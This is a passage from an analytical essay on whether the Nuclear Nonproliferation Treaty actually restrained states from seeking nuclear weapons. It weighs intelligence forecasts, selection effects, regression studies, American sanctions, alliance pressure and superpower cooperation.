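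The reasons they gave had little to do with any future treaty. They cited deep reluctance among the Japanese and, in Italy, national sentiment and that year's electoral swing to the left. West Germany had no significant uranium deposits and nowhere to test a bomb, and a weapons programme would have provoked the Soviet Union. West Germany had also promised its allies in 1954 not to make atomic weapons on its territory, so that agreement may have played some part.

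Italy, Japan and West Germany did not ratify the Nonproliferation Treaty until 1975 or 1976, after the ten years the estimate covered. They had signed it by 1970, and signing may have mattered. But long before then, analysts had predicted that the three countries would not build nuclear weapons, so the fact that they built none is weak evidence that the treaty restrained them.

The analysts' view of these countries changed within a few years. According to the National Security Archive, they considered weapons programmes in Sweden, West Germany and Japan unlikely in 1960, but listed all three as "likely" candidates in 1961. *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* reports that by late 1964 they again thought the odds were against a Japanese bomb and considered a German one unlikely. A baseline taken from the 1961 estimate could therefore be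 several states higher than one taken from the 1960 or 1964 estimate.

The regime may have mattered even where the forecasts were accurate. NIE 4-63 covered the years to mid-1973, and the Nonproliferation Treaty entered into force only in March 1970. An accurate forecast for that decade is almost no evidence about whether the treaty restrained anyone in the 1980s. NIE 4-63 also warned that peaceful nuclear programmes could lay the foundation for weapons programmes after the ten-year period.

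They also assumed that American protection would continue. They expected Japan to keep relying on the United States for its defence, and they wrote that German interest in a national bomb would rise if Germans began to doubt that their allies, especially the United States, would use nuclear weapons to defend them. Their forecast of restraint therefore describes a world without the two treaties but with the alliances. It can help estimate what the treaties added, but it cannot show how many countries would have built a bomb if the United States had withdrawn its protection or stopped opposing proliferation.

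### Splitting the gap

The difference between a forecast and the outcome has two parts:

forecast − outcome = (forecast − counterfactual) + (counterfactual − outcome)

The first part is forecasting error, and the second is the policy effect, counted here as the number of nuclear powers prevented. Only the total is observable, so any claim about the policy effect depends on an assumption about the error.

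If we take Kennedy's middle figure, 20 nuclear powers, as a firm prediction for 1975, he was predicting 16 more than the four that existed when he spoke. Only three appeared, if India counts, which is 13 fewer than predicted. The table shows how the policy effect changes with the share of those 16 countries that would have gone nuclear without the regime.

| Share that would have gone nuclear anyway | New nuclear powers without the regime | Forecasting error | Prevented by the regime |
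|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 0 | 13 |
| 75% | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| 50% | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 25% | 4 | 12 | 1 |

At about 19 percent the effect is zero. The popular argument silently adopts the top row.

The accuracy of past forecasts is a rough guide to which row is right. In Miller's data, analysts who attributed nuclear ambitions to a country in 1957 and 1958 were right in 14 of 32 cases, or 44 percent. If the same share of Kennedy's 16 countries had gone nuclear without the regime, there would have been seven new nuclear powers, and the regime would have prevented four of them. Four may be too high, because Miller counted a forecast as correct if a country merely pursued a bomb, and many countries that pursue one never get it. It may also be too low, because American pressure could have caused some of the apparent mistakes. Kennedy's guess may also have been better or worse than the analysts'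 judgements.

An accurate forecast is ambiguous in the same way. The agencies singled out the right two countries in NIE 4-63, so the gap was zero. There may have been no forecasting error and no policy effect. But the gap would also have been zero if the analysts had overlooked two other countries that policy then stopped from building a bomb.

### The explanation US intelligence gave in 1985

*The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1985), a secret memorandum on developing countries from the US National Intelligence Council, reviewed the major estimates issued since 1966 and tried to explain why so few new nuclear powers had appeared. Its main conclusion was that governments had weaker incentives to build nuclear weapons than analysts had once thought. Earlier analysts had known that politics and economics mattered but had found them hard to specify, so they projected technical progress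 in a straight line, as if any country able to build the weapons would eventually decide to do so.

Some incentives had also weakened for reasons unrelated to nonproliferation policy. In the early 1970s many people predicted that dozens of developing countries would have nuclear reactors by the 1990s, which would give them a source of plutonium. Then oil prices fell, growth in energy demand slowed and debts grew. By 1983 only eight developing countries had built or begun building power reactors.

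The National Intelligence Council also gave policy considerable credit. Its analysts wrote that, as a direct result of American initiatives, South Korea had abandoned work that could have led directly to a weapon and France had backed out of building a reprocessing plant in Pakistan. They thought the most important effect of such efforts was delay, which gave domestic opposition and economic pressures time to change what governments wanted. They believed that forecasting error and policy each accounted for some of the gap between the forecasts and what happened, but they did not estimate how much.

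The analysts were crediting their own government, and some of their evidence was weak. They suggested that the strength of an international norm might be visible only in hindsight, from how widely countries had respected it and what happened when one broke it. But a country with no interest in a bomb respects the norm too. The analysts were also too optimistic about some determined states, including Pakistan and North Korea, which both eventually built arsenals. They expected Pakistan to stop short of producing and stockpiling weapons before 1990, and found it hard to believe that North Korea would risk provoking the South into building a bomb.

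### The sceptics

The political scientist John Mueller gives policy much less credit. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010) he argued that most governments have seen nuclear weapons as expensive, of little practical use and likely to alarm their neighbours. If so, proliferation was slow because few countries wanted the bomb, and the forecasts were wrong when they were made. This explanation fits Canada and Italy well, but it fits South Korea badly if the 1985 analysts were right that American action ended its efforts.

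In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Hymans also concluded that the treaty does not deserve most of the credit for the slowdown in weapons projects. He counted 17 serious projects. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten begun since then had succeeded, and those took about 17 years. The slowdown was already clear in the 1970s and 1980s, but international inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s. However, his comparison covers only countries that had committed themselves to building a bomb, so it would miss any government that the treaty persuaded not to start.

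Hymans also argues that a counterfactual is plausible only if it changes as little of history as possible. Removing the Nonproliferation Treaty alone is a fairly small change. The United States and the Soviet Union would still have opposed the spread of nuclear weapons, and would probably have kept pressing their allies to go without them. A counterfactual with anything close to Kennedy's 20 nuclear powers would probably have to remove that opposition too, and the estimate would then measure the combined effect of the treaty and the two superpowers' foreign policies.

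## Did the Nonproliferation Treaty hold states back, or did only willing states join?

In a hypothetical world of 100 states, a treaty against nuclear weapons has no effect at all. Eighty states have no interest in the bomb, and all of them join. The other 20 are interested, and ten of them join. Half of the interested members and half of the interested nonmembers go on to pursue a bomb.

| | States | Interested in the bomb | Pursue it | Share that pursue it |
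|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 90 | 10 | 5 | 5.6% |
| Non-members | 10 | 10 | 5 | 50% |

In this hypothetical world, non-members are nine times as likely as members to pursue nuclear weapons, entirely because of a selection effect. If the treaty had instead stopped three of the five member programmes, the members' rate would fall from 5.6 to 2.2 percent, and the non-members' rate would still be 50 percent. Members would be far less likely than non-members to pursue weapons in either case, so someone who saw only one pair of rates could not tell whether the treaty had restrained any of its members.

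Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. Suppose powerful governments press all 20 interested states to join, while 50 of the uninterested states stay out. If the treaty has no effect, ten of the 50 members pursue the bomb and none of the non-members do, so membership seems to encourage proliferation. The Nonproliferation Treaty probably has some members that joined under pressure. But India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out, which suggests that the opposite kind of selection, in which interested states don't join, is stronger.

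### Screening and constraining

The political scientist von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, gave the two possibilities their usual names. A treaty screens when it attracts states that would have complied anyway, and it constrains when it changes what its members do. Von Stein argued that telling these apart requires accounting for everything that led states to join, including motives that nobody can observe directly. Von Stein applied this approach to an International Monetary Fund rule and found little sign of constraint. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed that result and added that any treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, as the imaginary treaty that stopped three programmes did. Evidence that willing states joined therefore does not show that the treaty failed to constrain unwilling ones.

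Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) gave a more general warning in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* Other researchers had observed that states mostly keep their treaties, even with little enforcement, and had concluded that future treaties would not need much either. Downs and colleagues largely accepted the observation but rejected the conclusion. They argued that compliance is often high because governments write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They called a treaty deep if it requires its members to act very differently from how they otherwise would. Members of a deep treaty have more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement.

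The Nonproliferation Treaty constrains some members more than others. It required almost nothing of Canada and a great deal of Iraq in the 1980s. An average compliance rate mostly reflects countries like Canada, because there are far more of them.

According to Bressler's summary for CSIS, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the Nonproliferation Treaty is an effect of nonproliferation rather than a cause. The order of events sometimes supports this view. South Africa dismantled its weapons before joining in 1991. Argentina and Brazil joined in the 1990s, after they had agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants. All three countries made the important decision before joining, although membership may have made that decision harder for later governments to reverse.

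Sceptics also call the treaty a "scrap of paper", because it has no means of enforcement of its own. Its defenders answer that inspections give other governments the information they need to impose penalties. They add that companies that run nuclear power stations could lose business if their government broke the treaty, so they have a reason to lobby against a weapons programme. Both mechanisms are plausible, but they show only how the treaty could constrain a state. In the 2000s, political scientists began to test systematically how often it did.

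### The first regressions

A regression estimates how strongly one factor, such as treaty membership, is associated with an outcome among states that are alike in other measured respects. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a dataset that divided progress toward nuclear weapons into three stages. They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a state that has not yet taken a step will take it in a given year. They also used a multinomial logit, which estimates which stage a state is likely to be in.

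Singh and Way found that states were more likely to move towards nuclear weapons if they were economically developed, faced external threats, lacked a great power's promise of protection and had few ties to the world economy. These factors matter for judging the treaty because they may also influence who joins. A state with a dangerous rival and no protector has a reason both to want the bomb and to stay out of the treaty. A researcher who doesn't account for such rivals will credit the treaty with restraint that occurred because member states didn't face them.

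Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke's *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (2006) divides proliferation into two stages, in which a state first sets up a weapons programme and may later acquire weapons. In the accompanying article, Jo and Gartzke found that members of the treaty were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that the treaty had not deterred proliferation in the international system as a whole.

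A treaty that only screens would produce both findings, even though they seem to conflict. In the imaginary world of 100 states, members pursue the bomb far less often than non-members, yet ten states pursue it whether or not the treaty exists. Sorting states into members and non-members changes the rate in each group but not the total. The finding about the whole system is weaker evidence than the one about members, because there is only one international system to observe, and nuclear technology was spreading and alliances were changing while the treaty gained members.

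Later studies reached conflicting results. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted 13 quantitative studies of the link between the treaty and proliferation, a count Bressler repeats. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation. The other seven found mixed results or no relationship strong enough to rule out chance.

This tally is weak evidence of whether the treaty worked. The 13 studies are far from independent, because they all draw on the same small set of known weapons programmes. With so few programmes, even a large effect can fail to reach statistical significance, so the seven studies that found no significant effect don't show that the treaty had none. The six that found a negative link don't establish that the treaty worked either, because screening alone would produce such a link.

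### Few cases and doubtful dates

*The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan, 2009) argues that five problems recurred in this research. The first was that nobody knows exactly when many nuclear programmes began and ended, and researchers seldom checked whether their results would hold with other plausible dates.

The date a weapons program ended can change how a state is classified. South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975, while the United States was pressing it to give up its weapons work. A researcher who thinks the work ended that year will record a state that stopped when it joined, while one who thinks it went on for several years will record a member that pursued the bomb. Since Bressler names only five members that tried to cheat, two more cases like this would raise the count by 40 percent.

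The second problem was poor measurement. Researchers had left out factors such as prestige and the power of nuclear bureaucracies, and they had measured others crudely, including the nonproliferation regime itself. A variable that records only whether a country is a member gives Iraq in 1985 and Japan in 2005 the same value, even though inspectors in Iraq checked only what its government had declared, while those in Japan also looked for undeclared plants.

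Montgomery and Sagan also complained that researchers often picked methods and datasets for convenience, that some findings only confirmed what people already believed, and that others left out information policymakers would need. They used the 1999 Kargil war, which India and Pakistan fought after both had tested nuclear weapons, to show the danger of relying on ready-made datasets and the value of studying unusual cases closely.

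In 2016 the political scientist Mark Bell tested how well 31 variables from this literature accounted for the spread of nuclear weapons. *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?* (Solingen and Malnight 2023) describes his three techniques. Extreme bounds analysis reruns a regression with many combinations of variables to see whether a result depends on which other variables are included. Cross-validation builds a model from some of the cases and uses it to predict the rest. Random forests combine many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the cases into groups, and can pick up patterns that a simple regression would miss. Bell found that no variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation, and that the models predicted it little better than an extremely simple one did.

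This result is a reason not to use the regressions to forecast the next nuclear state, but it does not show that the treaty failed. Most countries do not pursue nuclear weapons in most years, so a forecast of restraint is nearly always right. Even a factor that does affect proliferation can therefore improve the forecasts only slightly. Bell warned that a weak correlation does not prove that a factor has no effect.

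Solingen and Malnight agreed with most of Bell's criticisms and blamed part of the problem on measurement. Researchers often use trade as a share of the economy to measure a government's commitment to the world economy. But President Park Chung-hee turned South Korea towards the world economy in 1964, when its trade was still very low, so this measure would have classed the country as closed. They also pointed out that counting each country once a year inflates the number of observations, because the years are not independent. A programme that lasts 12 years counts as 12 observations, even though the government decided to start it only once.

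Kaplow and Gartzke (2016) drew a more hopeful lesson from prediction tests. Their report *Predicting Proliferation*, which shares its title with Yusuf's survey, used the tests to compare theories that each had support from some regression. An explanation that fits only the cases used to devise it will usually do badly on new ones, so the tests are useful for discarding explanations. But they do not remove the selection effect. In the imaginary world, treaty membership would predict very well whether a state pursued nuclear weapons and still have no influence on that choice.

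### How Fuhrmann and Lupu dealt with selection

Fuhrmann and Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) is the most careful attempt to remove the selection effect. To do this, they needed to know how inclined each government was to join the treaty, separately from whether it did.

They used a method that Lupu had developed to infer governments' preferences from the treaties they ratify. It resembles how political scientists use hundreds of votes to place legislators on a scale, with those who usually vote together close to each other, and then estimate how each would vote on a particular bill. Lupu treated ratification as a vote and used about 280 treaties to place countries in the same way. A country's position gave an estimated probability that it would ratify the Nonproliferation Treaty. A government that had joined most of the other treaties that typical Nonproliferation Treaty members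 had joined would get a high probability, even if it had not joined the Nonproliferation Treaty itself.

Fuhrmann and Lupu then matched country-years (one country in one year) inside the treaty with country-years outside it that had a similar estimated probability of ratification and were alike on other variables. Matching drops country-years with no close counterpart, which removes most of the members that nobody suspected of wanting a bomb.

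In the imaginary world, perfect matching would discard the 80 uninterested members and compare the ten interested members with the ten interested non-members. If the treaty had no effect, half of each group would pursue the bomb. If it had stopped three programmes, 20 percent of the interested members would pursue the bomb, compared with 50 percent of the interested non-members. That 30-point gap would be the treaty's true effect on the states it could affect.

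Fuhrmann and Lupu ran a regression on the matched country-years. They estimated that a country outside the treaty had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for a member, a reduction of 83 percent. Members were also less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Bressler considers this the most credible statistical answer so far.

### What the two percentages measure

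It is tempting to read 6.65 percent as the chance that a non-member will start a weapons programme in any one year, and then to compound it. Over ten years the chance of at least one start would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0665)^10 ≈ 50 percent

The same calculation for members, at 1.14 percent a year over 50 years, gives about 44 percent. That would mean roughly 80 of the treaty's members had started weapons programmes. Even if the matched members were more tempted than most, this is far more than the handful of known cases.

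The figures make sense only as the share of country-years in which a programme was under way. Bressler describes the outcome as whether a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year, so a country with a ten-year programme counts ten times. Compounding the figures across years would be wrong because it would treat each year of the same programme as a separate chance to begin one.

The 83 percent reduction is therefore a reduction in the number of years states spent pursuing nuclear weapons. In 1,000 country-years outside the treaty, a rate of 6.65 percent comes to about 67 years of pursuit. Those could be seven programmes of nine or ten years each, or 13 programmes of about five years. Membership could lower the total by discouraging governments from starting, or by making them give up sooner. The estimate does not separate these two effects, so it cannot be used to work out how many programmes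 the treaty prevented.

A study that counts years of pursuit may even treat delay as evidence against the treaty. Suppose a member has to hide its work from inspectors, so a programme that would have taken seven years takes 17. The treaty has delayed the bomb by ten years, but the data show ten more years of pursuit by a member.

Looking only at whether states acquired nuclear weapons avoids this problem but leaves very few cases. Only India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired them since the treaty opened for signature. The first three had not joined the treaty at the time, and North Korea tested its first weapon after announcing its withdrawal. With only four cases, a statistical model can add little to what a historian could learn by reading about them.

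### What hidden intentions could do to the result

Matching works only if the measured variables capture how much each government wanted the bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that their variables do this imperfectly, and the part that the variables miss is also what governments try hardest to conceal.

To see how much damage this could do, suppose that only interested states ever pursue nuclear weapons, and that interested states are still more common among the matched non-members than among the matched members. Let *R* be the number of times more common they are. The treaty's true effect on an interested state would then be:

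true reduction = 1 − (1.14 ÷ 6.65) × *R*

| How many times more common interested states are outside the treaty, after matching (*R*) | True reduction in pursuit |
|---|---|
| 1 (matching worked perfectly) | 83% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 5.8 | 0% |

So for the treaty to have had no effect, states interested in nuclear weapons would have to be almost six times as common among the matched non-members as among the members. Fuhrmann and Lupu reached a similar judgement from their own sensitivity tests, which calculate how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to influence both joining the treaty and pursuing weapons to overturn the result. Bressler reports that this influence would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of the effect. But a weaker factor could still account for half of the effect or more.

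A sixfold difference is certainly believable before any matching. In the imaginary world, interested states made up all of the non-members and one in nine of the members, which is a ninefold difference. It is less clear how much of such a difference a country's record on other treaties can reveal. Most multilateral treaties deal with matters such as trade, crime or pollution, and a government can ratify them all while working on a bomb. Even a record of ratifying arms control treaties can be misleading. India and Israel both ratified the partial test ban within six months of its signing in August 1963, and both went on to build nuclear weapons.

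Errors in the record of which states pursued the bomb could bias the estimate in either direction. Members that break their promise have more reason than non-members to hide their work, so their programmes may be missing from the data, which would make the treaty look more effective than it was. But inspectors also examine members most thoroughly, so more of members' secret programmes may have been discovered, and the estimate would then understate the treaty's effect.

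The study is good evidence that the treaty restrained some states, because bias could explain the whole 83 percent reduction only if matching had removed almost none of that bias. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect. If states interested in nuclear weapons were still three times as common outside the treaty as inside it after matching, which is plausible, the true reduction would be about 50 percent.

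Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate of the treaty's effect may also include some of the effect of the pressure that brought states into it. American threats were at least part of the reason South Korea gave up its weapons work, and researchers who study sanctions would credit those threats. In a regression, a country that gives in to such threats and ratifies at the same time counts as evidence that membership works.

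### A shrinking comparison group

In 1980 a researcher could compare the treaty's members with many non-members, including Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Spain, South Africa and the nuclear-armed states that had refused to sign. Nearly all of these non-members joined over the next two decades.

Only five members of the United Nations are now outside the treaty, if North Korea counts as having left. Four of them already have nuclear weapons, so they can no longer decide whether to seek a first one. The fifth, South Sudan, is one of the poorest countries in the world, so comparing it with Japan or Brazil would not show how the treaty affected them.

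Near-universal membership is a diplomatic success, but it makes the treaty's effect almost impossible to measure from current data. Matching compares members with similar non-members, and since the 1990s there have been almost no non-members. A regression that includes recent years will still produce an estimate, but by extrapolating from older cases or from very different countries.

Including the years before 1968 creates another difficulty. No country could be a member then, so counting those years as non-membership makes the comparison partly one between the periods before and after the treaty. Other changes between those periods can then be mistaken for an effect of the treaty.

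The usable evidence comes mainly from the 1970s and 1980s, when countries with similar prospects were still divided between members and non-members. It is a weak guide to how many of today's members would seek the bomb if the treaty collapsed, partly because a collapse would differ from one country staying out of a treaty that all its neighbours had joined.

### Causes that change over time

Evidence from the 1970s would still be a good guide if the same conditions led countries to seek nuclear weapons in every period. The political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow tested whether they did in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), which he summarises in *Research*. Most earlier studies had assumed that the causes of proliferation were the same in 2010 as in 1945. Kaplow built a model from one span of years, tested how well it predicted proliferation in other periods, then moved the span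 along and repeated the test. If the causes were constant, a model built from early decades should predict later decades about as well as early ones.

The drivers of proliferation shifted over time. Kaplow suggests three reasons to expect this: nuclear technology became easier to obtain, the strategic environment changed, and the nonproliferation regime came into being. An estimate that averages over the whole nuclear age may therefore not accurately describe any single decade. Two countries that were alike in the ways that mattered in 1965 may also have been poorly matched in 1990, when different features mattered.

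A standard regression will also miss part of the regime's effect if the regime helped to change the conditions that lead states to seek nuclear weapons. If stopping one country's programme also reassures a neighbour, a researcher who compares only countries facing the same level of threat will not count the neighbour's restraint as an effect of the treaty, because the lower threat is treated as a separate cause. In that case, better statistical controls would make the treaty look less effective than it was.

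In a 2022 article covering 1968 to 2010, Kaplow found that treaty members were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when there had been more violations of the regime in recent years. Kaplow argues that each government is willing to comply only as long as the others do, and judges their intentions by the regime's track record. But the pattern could have other causes, such as a tense period that drove several countries towards the bomb at once, without any of them reacting to another's cheating.

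If Kaplow is right, though, the treaty's effect could shrink quickly after a few visible failures, even if the long-run average looked reassuring.

The treaty may also have encouraged some states to seek nuclear weapons. It promises help with civilian nuclear technology, part of which the IAEA delivers through its Technical Cooperation programme. In a 2014 article, Robert Brown and Kaplow found that countries receiving assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the processes for making and handling reactor fuel) were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The help may have made a weapons programme cheaper. But a government that already wanted a bomb would have had good reason to ask for this kind of assistance, so the selection problem that weakens the evidence for the treaty also weakens this evidence against it.

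### Whether statistics can answer the question

Bressler doubts that statistical work will ever settle whether the treaty held states back. In Bressler's view, this may be what the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call a "fundamentally unidentified question", one that no available data could answer because the supposed cause is too entangled with everything else. More data, or even perfectly accurate dates for every programme, would not help, because governments would still have chosen for themselves whether to join.

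One way around this problem might be to use an instrumental variable, something that pushes some countries to join but has no other connection with whether they seek the bomb. If countries had drawn lots to decide which of them had to hold a ratification vote first, the draw would have qualified. The actual reasons for joining may also be connected with whether a country wants a bomb. Pressure from an ally may come with a promise of protection, which reduces the need for one. The prospect of civilian nuclear aid attracts countries that want reactors, and some of those may want plutonium. No one has yet found a convincing instrument for the treaty.

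Bressler therefore concludes that Fuhrmann and Lupu's results are strong evidence of a large effect if hidden differences between members and non-members are limited. That seems fair, but the condition concerns governments' secret intentions, which more regressions on the same data are unlikely to reveal. Archives and interviews sometimes reveal them, which is why Bressler recommends in-depth studies of individual countries.

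Peh and Park (2026) argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that neither the treaty nor the IAEA was designed to enforce anything, so it makes little sense to judge them only by whether new nuclear states appear. They propose assessing how well the two institutions detect violations. They divide detection into three parts: screening, which assesses how likely each state is to break the rules; monitoring of each state's declared materials and activities; and verification, in which inspectors check declarations and investigate discrepancies.

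Peh and Park use "screening" more broadly than von Stein does, and much more favourably. The tendency of willing states to join makes it harder to estimate the treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members, but Peh and Park see it as useful to other governments. A country that refuses to sign, as India did, reveals something about its plans, and foreign intelligence agencies can concentrate on it. A treaty that only screened could still help to prevent proliferation if other governments acted on what they learned. The effect would come from their sanctions or diplomacy and would not show up as better behaviour by members.

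Peh and Park apply this standard to North Korea, usually cited as the leading example of the treaty's failure. They argue that the regime worked there up to 2003 because inspectors exposed violations, which made possible both United Nations action and the 1994 Agreed Framework, in which North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. They also point out that if success means having no violators, as is usually assumed, then every violator the inspectors catch counts as a failure.

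They are right about the scoring, but detection is only a step towards prevention, and North Korea still built the bomb. It is also hard to measure what share of violations inspectors detect, because that requires knowing the total, including those nobody found. Until the Gulf War exposed its weapons programme, Iraq would have appeared in almost any dataset as a compliant treaty member.

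## What else kept states from building nuclear weapons?

While governments were joining the Nonproliferation Treaty, the United States was also threatening to cut off aid to countries that sought nuclear weapons, promising to defend its allies, and pressing other exporters not to sell sensitive equipment. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, list these tools and several more, including sabotage and threats of preventive war, and conclude that together they succeeded. Any of these tools could explain restraint that researchers studying the treaty attribute to it.

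### American sanctions

Sanctions look like a poor way to stop a weapons programme. Nicholas Miller found that American sanctions ended an ongoing programme in only three of 22 cases. The failures include sanctions on South Africa from 1975 to 1982, on Pakistan in 1977–78 and on North Korea since 2002.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argued that imposed sanctions have a low success rate because the threat of sanctions works. A government that depends on the United States has a lot to lose, so it never starts a weapons programme if it believes the threat. Most of the governments that go ahead depend little on the United States or want the bomb enough to accept the penalties. Sanctions therefore fall mainly on the governments they are least likely to sway. Matthew Fuhrmann, in a roundtable on Miller's 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb* by Saunders, Coe and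 colleagues (2019), compares this to speeding fines. The number of tickets is a poor measure of how well the fines work because it leaves out the drivers who slowed down.

Suppose 20 governments want nuclear weapons, and the United States threatens to sanction any that start a programme. Fifteen of them depend heavily on the United States, and the threat deters 14 of those. The other one doubts the threat, starts a programme and gives it up when the United States imposes sanctions. The five governments that don't depend heavily on the United States start programmes and continue them despite sanctions. The United States has then imposed sanctions six times and succeeded once, a rate of 17 percent, but its policy has stopped 15 of the 20 governments from building nuclear weapons.

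Miller could test this argument because the threat became credible at a known time. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress began in 1976 to pass laws that committed the United States to punish countries that took certain steps towards a weapon. Before then, governments had less reason to expect a penalty. If the threat deterred anyone, dependence on the United States should have discouraged weapons programmes more after 1976 than before.

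Miller used data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, and measured dependence on the United States by trade, economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops. Dependent countries were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the sanctions policy was in place. This held whether or not Miller accounted for treaty membership, which was itself associated with less pursuit. The dates of nuclear programmes are also consistent with an effect of sanctions. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980. Only Iran and Iraq, which depended very little on the United States, did so afterwards. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) concluded that deterrence by sanctions "largely accounts" for the decline.

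Sanctions can still work after a programme has started if its leaders misjudged the penalty. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before Congress acted, so they had little reason to expect sanctions. Iraq and, for a time, Iran backed down after many countries joined in sanctions that were harsher than either had expected.

The main difficulty is that several things changed at about the same time. The treaty took effect in 1970, the main exporters began coordinating their rules in 1975, and the American laws followed in 1976. Fuhrmann pointed out that comparing the years before and after 1976 may pick up the effect of the treaty's existence. Also comparing the years before and after 1970 would not help much, because the period after 1970 and the period after 1976 overlap almost completely.

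Miller agreed that the treaty's contribution is hard to isolate. He replied that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was in force but the threat of sanctions was still weak. None of the four had ratified the treaty when its programme began, so these cases show only that the treaty did not deter countries outside it, not how it affected members.

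Miller's better argument rests on which countries stopped starting nuclear weapons programmes. No country firmly aligned with the United States has begun one since the late 1970s, although several other countries have. The treaty and the export rules applied to both groups, so they do not easily explain the difference. American protection might explain it, but allies already had that protection before 1976, and several of them started programmes anyway.

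Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the roundtable, objected that Miller mostly inferred leaders' beliefs from their actions, and Miller agreed that more documents from the threatened governments would have helped. Jayita Sarkar, also a reviewer, pointed out that President Carter waived restrictions so that India could keep receiving reactor fuel, and that the United States played down Pakistan's programme when it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. The United States therefore enforced its policy unevenly. But both programmes predated the sanctions laws, so these cases are weak evidence about whether the laws deterred new programmes.

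### Protecting allies and threatening them

A country with a powerful protector has less need for its own bomb. But by Gene Gerzhoy's count, 12 of the 27 countries under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons anyway. Allies could never be sure the protection would last.

Gerzhoy argued in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) that a protector must also threaten to abandon an ally that seeks nuclear weapons, and promise to stay if the ally stops trying to build them. The threat works only if the ally depends on its protector for defence.

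His main case is West Germany between 1954 and 1969. The United States had hundreds of thousands of troops there and gave West German forces physical access to American nuclear weapons. Even so, West German leaders were interested in a bomb and gave up the idea only after American threats and assurances.

Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, found this history convincing but thought Gerzhoy was unclear about how much reassurance an ally needs. American troops were not enough for West Germany, one of the most capable non-nuclear countries. President Johnson removed the main obstacle to Soviet agreement on the Nonproliferation Treaty when he abandoned the Multilateral Force, a planned NATO fleet with nuclear missiles under joint control. But that decision also renewed West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons, at least for a while.

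South Korea began its weapons work in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn about 20,000 troops from the country. It then arranged to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States blocked the purchase by threatening to stop supplying fuel and equipment for an American reactor under construction in South Korea, and by promising to keep its remaining troops there (Verdier 2008, *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*).

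The United States put similar pressure on Taiwan in 1975–76. Taiwan had ratified the treaty in 1970, but membership alone had not stopped it from working towards a bomb. The first round of pressure did not end the work for good either. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA defected, and the United States then made Taiwan shut down its research reactor. Macdonald suggests that, even if Taiwan took the early threats seriously, it may have persisted because it expected the United States to abandon it regardless, or because it thought it could keep the work secret.

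These cases are good evidence that pressure can stop an ally that wants a bomb, but weaker evidence about guarantees alone, because the United States used threats and promises together in all three. A simple comparison of allies with other countries would not show whether guarantees work, because the United States tends to protect countries that face serious threats, which also give them more reason to want a bomb. Anderson and colleagues also note that an alliance can threaten its adversaries and make them want nuclear weapons more.

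A security guarantee to one country can also help keep another from building nuclear weapons. In 1963 Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could build nuclear weapons quickly but did not want to, and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. If that was true, American pressure on West Germany also helped keep Sweden from building a bomb, although Sweden was not in NATO.

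### Cooperation between the superpowers

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in a 2015 article that the United States could not have limited the spread of nuclear weapons without the Soviet Union. If the United States had let its allies build the bomb, the Soviet Union would have let its own allies do the same. Neither side would have gained much over the other, and both would have lost influence over their newly armed allies, so they were better off cooperating to stop everyone. According to the reviews introduced by Maddux and Macdonald (2017) in *Article Review Forum 68*, cooperation also let the superpowers share the burden of enforcement. That burden was manageable only if most countries complied willingly.

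Some evidence suggests that American officials reasoned this way. Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help with nuclear weapons. The Gilpatric committee, which advised Johnson after China's first test, recognised that the United States could stop proliferation only with Soviet cooperation. Coe and Vaynman also found that from the mid-1960s the United States opposed nuclear weapons in every country it suspected of wanting them, friendly or not.

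Critics mostly dispute why the superpowers began to cooperate. The historian Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany, and to the Soviet Union's growing nuclear strength, which forced both sides to seek stability in Europe. Coe and Vaynman emphasise France's arsenal, but Miller thinks China's nuclear test did more to change American policy.

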